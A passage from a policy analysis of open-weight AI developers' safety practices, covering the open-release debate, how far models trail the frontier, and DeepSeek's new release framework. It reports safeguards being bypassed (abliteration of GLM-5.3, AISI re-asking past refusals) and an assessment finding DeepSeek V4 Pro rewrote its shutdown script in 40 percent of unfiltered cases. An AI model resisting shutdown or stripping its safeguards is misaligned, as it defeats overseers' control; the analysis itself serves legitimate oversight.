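However, this is a poor test of whether the European rules work. The European Commission couldn't fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence. Any framework that Mistral has given regulators privately would also not have raised its score in the index.

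Someone assessing Mistral should ask whether it has sent regulators a framework and whether it will share a summary. If it won't share one, customers still have nothing to rely on, even if the regulators are satisfied.

### The argument over open release

The UK's AISI lists several benefits of open release in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to the developer. It can also adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't later change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

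DeepSeek similarly argues that openness speeds up research, encourages innovation and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Z.ai puts more weight on who holds power. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports its argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced cyber-defence tools rather than depend on a few closed providers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack is a good example of what Z.ai has in mind.

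Critics mainly argue that nobody can undo an open release. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve its filters or switch the model off. A company that releases its weights permanently loses all of these options once people have copies. Transformer cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that turned out after release to be capable of generating child sexual abuse material. Its original hosts eventually took it down, but copies still circulate widely.

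Anyone with the weights can also weaken a model's refusals. Anthropic did this to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with a technique called abliteration, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In a related test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack. The work took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

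Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this argument. But two government bodies agree with it on the central point. In its full report on the previous version, GLM-5.2, CAISI notes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist ordinary jailbreaks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals just by asking again.

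The argument that open release allows outside scrutiny is weaker than its supporters suggest, at least for tests of behaviour, because outside groups can run these without a model's weights. Two Chinese groups, Fangcun AI and Concordia AI, tested DeepSeek's models this way this autumn. Fangcun AI used the same public service as any other customer, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, and Concordia AI also sent its requests through an online service. Researchers do need the weights to study a model's internal workings.

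A company can therefore release a model openly without being careless, but only if it first checks what the model can do without any filters, because somebody will use it that way.

Only a few of the index's indicators penalise openness itself. The clearest example is the indicator mentioned earlier on training away a model's protections. Watermarking is a partial case, since users who run a model themselves can often remove the marks. If reviewers weighted the nine current harms indicators equally, each would be worth at most about 0.07 points of a company's overall score. Giving all four open-weight companies full marks on both indicators would narrow the gap between the two groups by at most about 0.12 points, leaving the other 1.3 points.

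### Whether trailing companies need fewer precautions

A company behind the frontier can argue, with some justification, that its model adds little danger because stronger ones already exist. The EU's Code exempts a model from its security requirements if people can already download a more capable one, since there is little point in protecting a model from theft when a better one is free.

How much this excuses depends partly on how far the companies are behind the frontier. AISI and CAISI both estimated the lag by matching an open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates.

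| Tester and subject | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, separate hacking skills | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
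| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the best open-weight models seem to be catching up. They do worse at carrying out a long attack from beginning to end. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable. On one set of long attack scenarios, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but never finished a challenge.

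GLM-5.3's results suggest that the lag was still about four months in August. On a test of attacks against the Chrome browser, the model produced 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April, produced 56. AISI had counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. In Z.ai's own results, however, GLM-5.3 was well behind the later Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks.

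These comparisons understate the risk of open-weight models because they compare a model without safeguards to one that has them. Someone who wants to use Opus 4.6 for a crime has to get past Anthropic's filters and avoid losing their account, while someone using GLM-5.2 needs only enough computing power to run it. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

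The danger an open release adds should be judged against the strongest model people could already download, not against the best closed model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier, but according to CAISI it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so it gave people something new to use without supervision. A model that also trails other open-weight models adds much less danger.

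Distance from the frontier may partly justify the newcomers' low grades for risk assessment. It doesn't justify their grades for governance, because a company can protect whistleblowers however capable its models are. It also doesn't excuse xAI's sexualised images, because producing them didn't require an especially capable model.

### Severe-risk tests by Chinese companies

In June, the Future of Life Institute found no details of tests for severe risks in the documents for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Z.ai had published a score on a public hacking benchmark, but presented it as evidence of the model's ability rather than its risk. According to the Bulgarian article, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years, and found published safety tests for only 3.6 percent, or about 31 models.

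In July, policy analysts warned that the rapid progress of models such as GLM-5.2 could soon lead Beijing to regulate differently (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay and then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

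The two-week delay shows that a company with an open-weight strategy can hold a model back. Earlier evidence of companies holding models back covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay was short, however, and Anthropic later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques.

DeepSeek has now gone further on disclosure by commissioning Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. They agreed the fee in advance, so it didn't depend on the results. A paid evaluator may still hope for more work, but the findings aren't especially flattering. Without filters, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with them.

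Concordia AI found the model less dangerous than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It also warned that lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in use, because the model's safeguards failed so easily under attack. The report came out on 26 November, more than three months after the date in the model's name, so it wasn't available to customers who adopted the model in August.

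A week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published its first public safety framework, a 12-page policy on severe risks. This was 24 months after its first model at GPT-4's level, by the count used earlier for the other companies. OpenAI took nine months, the longest among the established labs. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek's framework could restrict future open releases.

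The policy sorts models into three levels, according to Inc. Russia. A first-level model is weaker than the best open-weight models in the relevant area, and DeepSeek can release it after the standard checks. A second-level model matches or beats the best open-weight models but trails the best closed ones, and it needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. A third-level model matches the best closed models in at least one dangerous area, and DeepSeek must establish a sufficient safety margin before releasing the weights. If it can't, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities.

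DeepSeek judges each area separately, so a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking would still face the strictest rules. Approval for use on DeepSeek's website doesn't cover releasing the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company also plans to test models it may release for download without the protections built into its own service. These rules are sensible for an open-weight developer, and they answer the critics' main point better than a promise of stronger refusals would.

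The levels depend on what competitors have released, which is a weakness. If another company published a model that could help design a pathogen, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into the first level, although it might be just as dangerous in practice. The clauses about competitors in the established labs' frameworks have a similar flaw. DeepSeek also documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders may never see the reasoning behind a release.

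Both companies changed course within four months, and there is no public evidence that either had suddenly hired many more safety researchers. Their models had become more capable, and the government's guidance had become more explicit. Regulation and distance from the frontier could therefore explain the change at least as well as research depth. The policy's first real test will come when DeepSeek has a model at the second or third level and must decide whether to publish the assessment and whether to withhold the weights.
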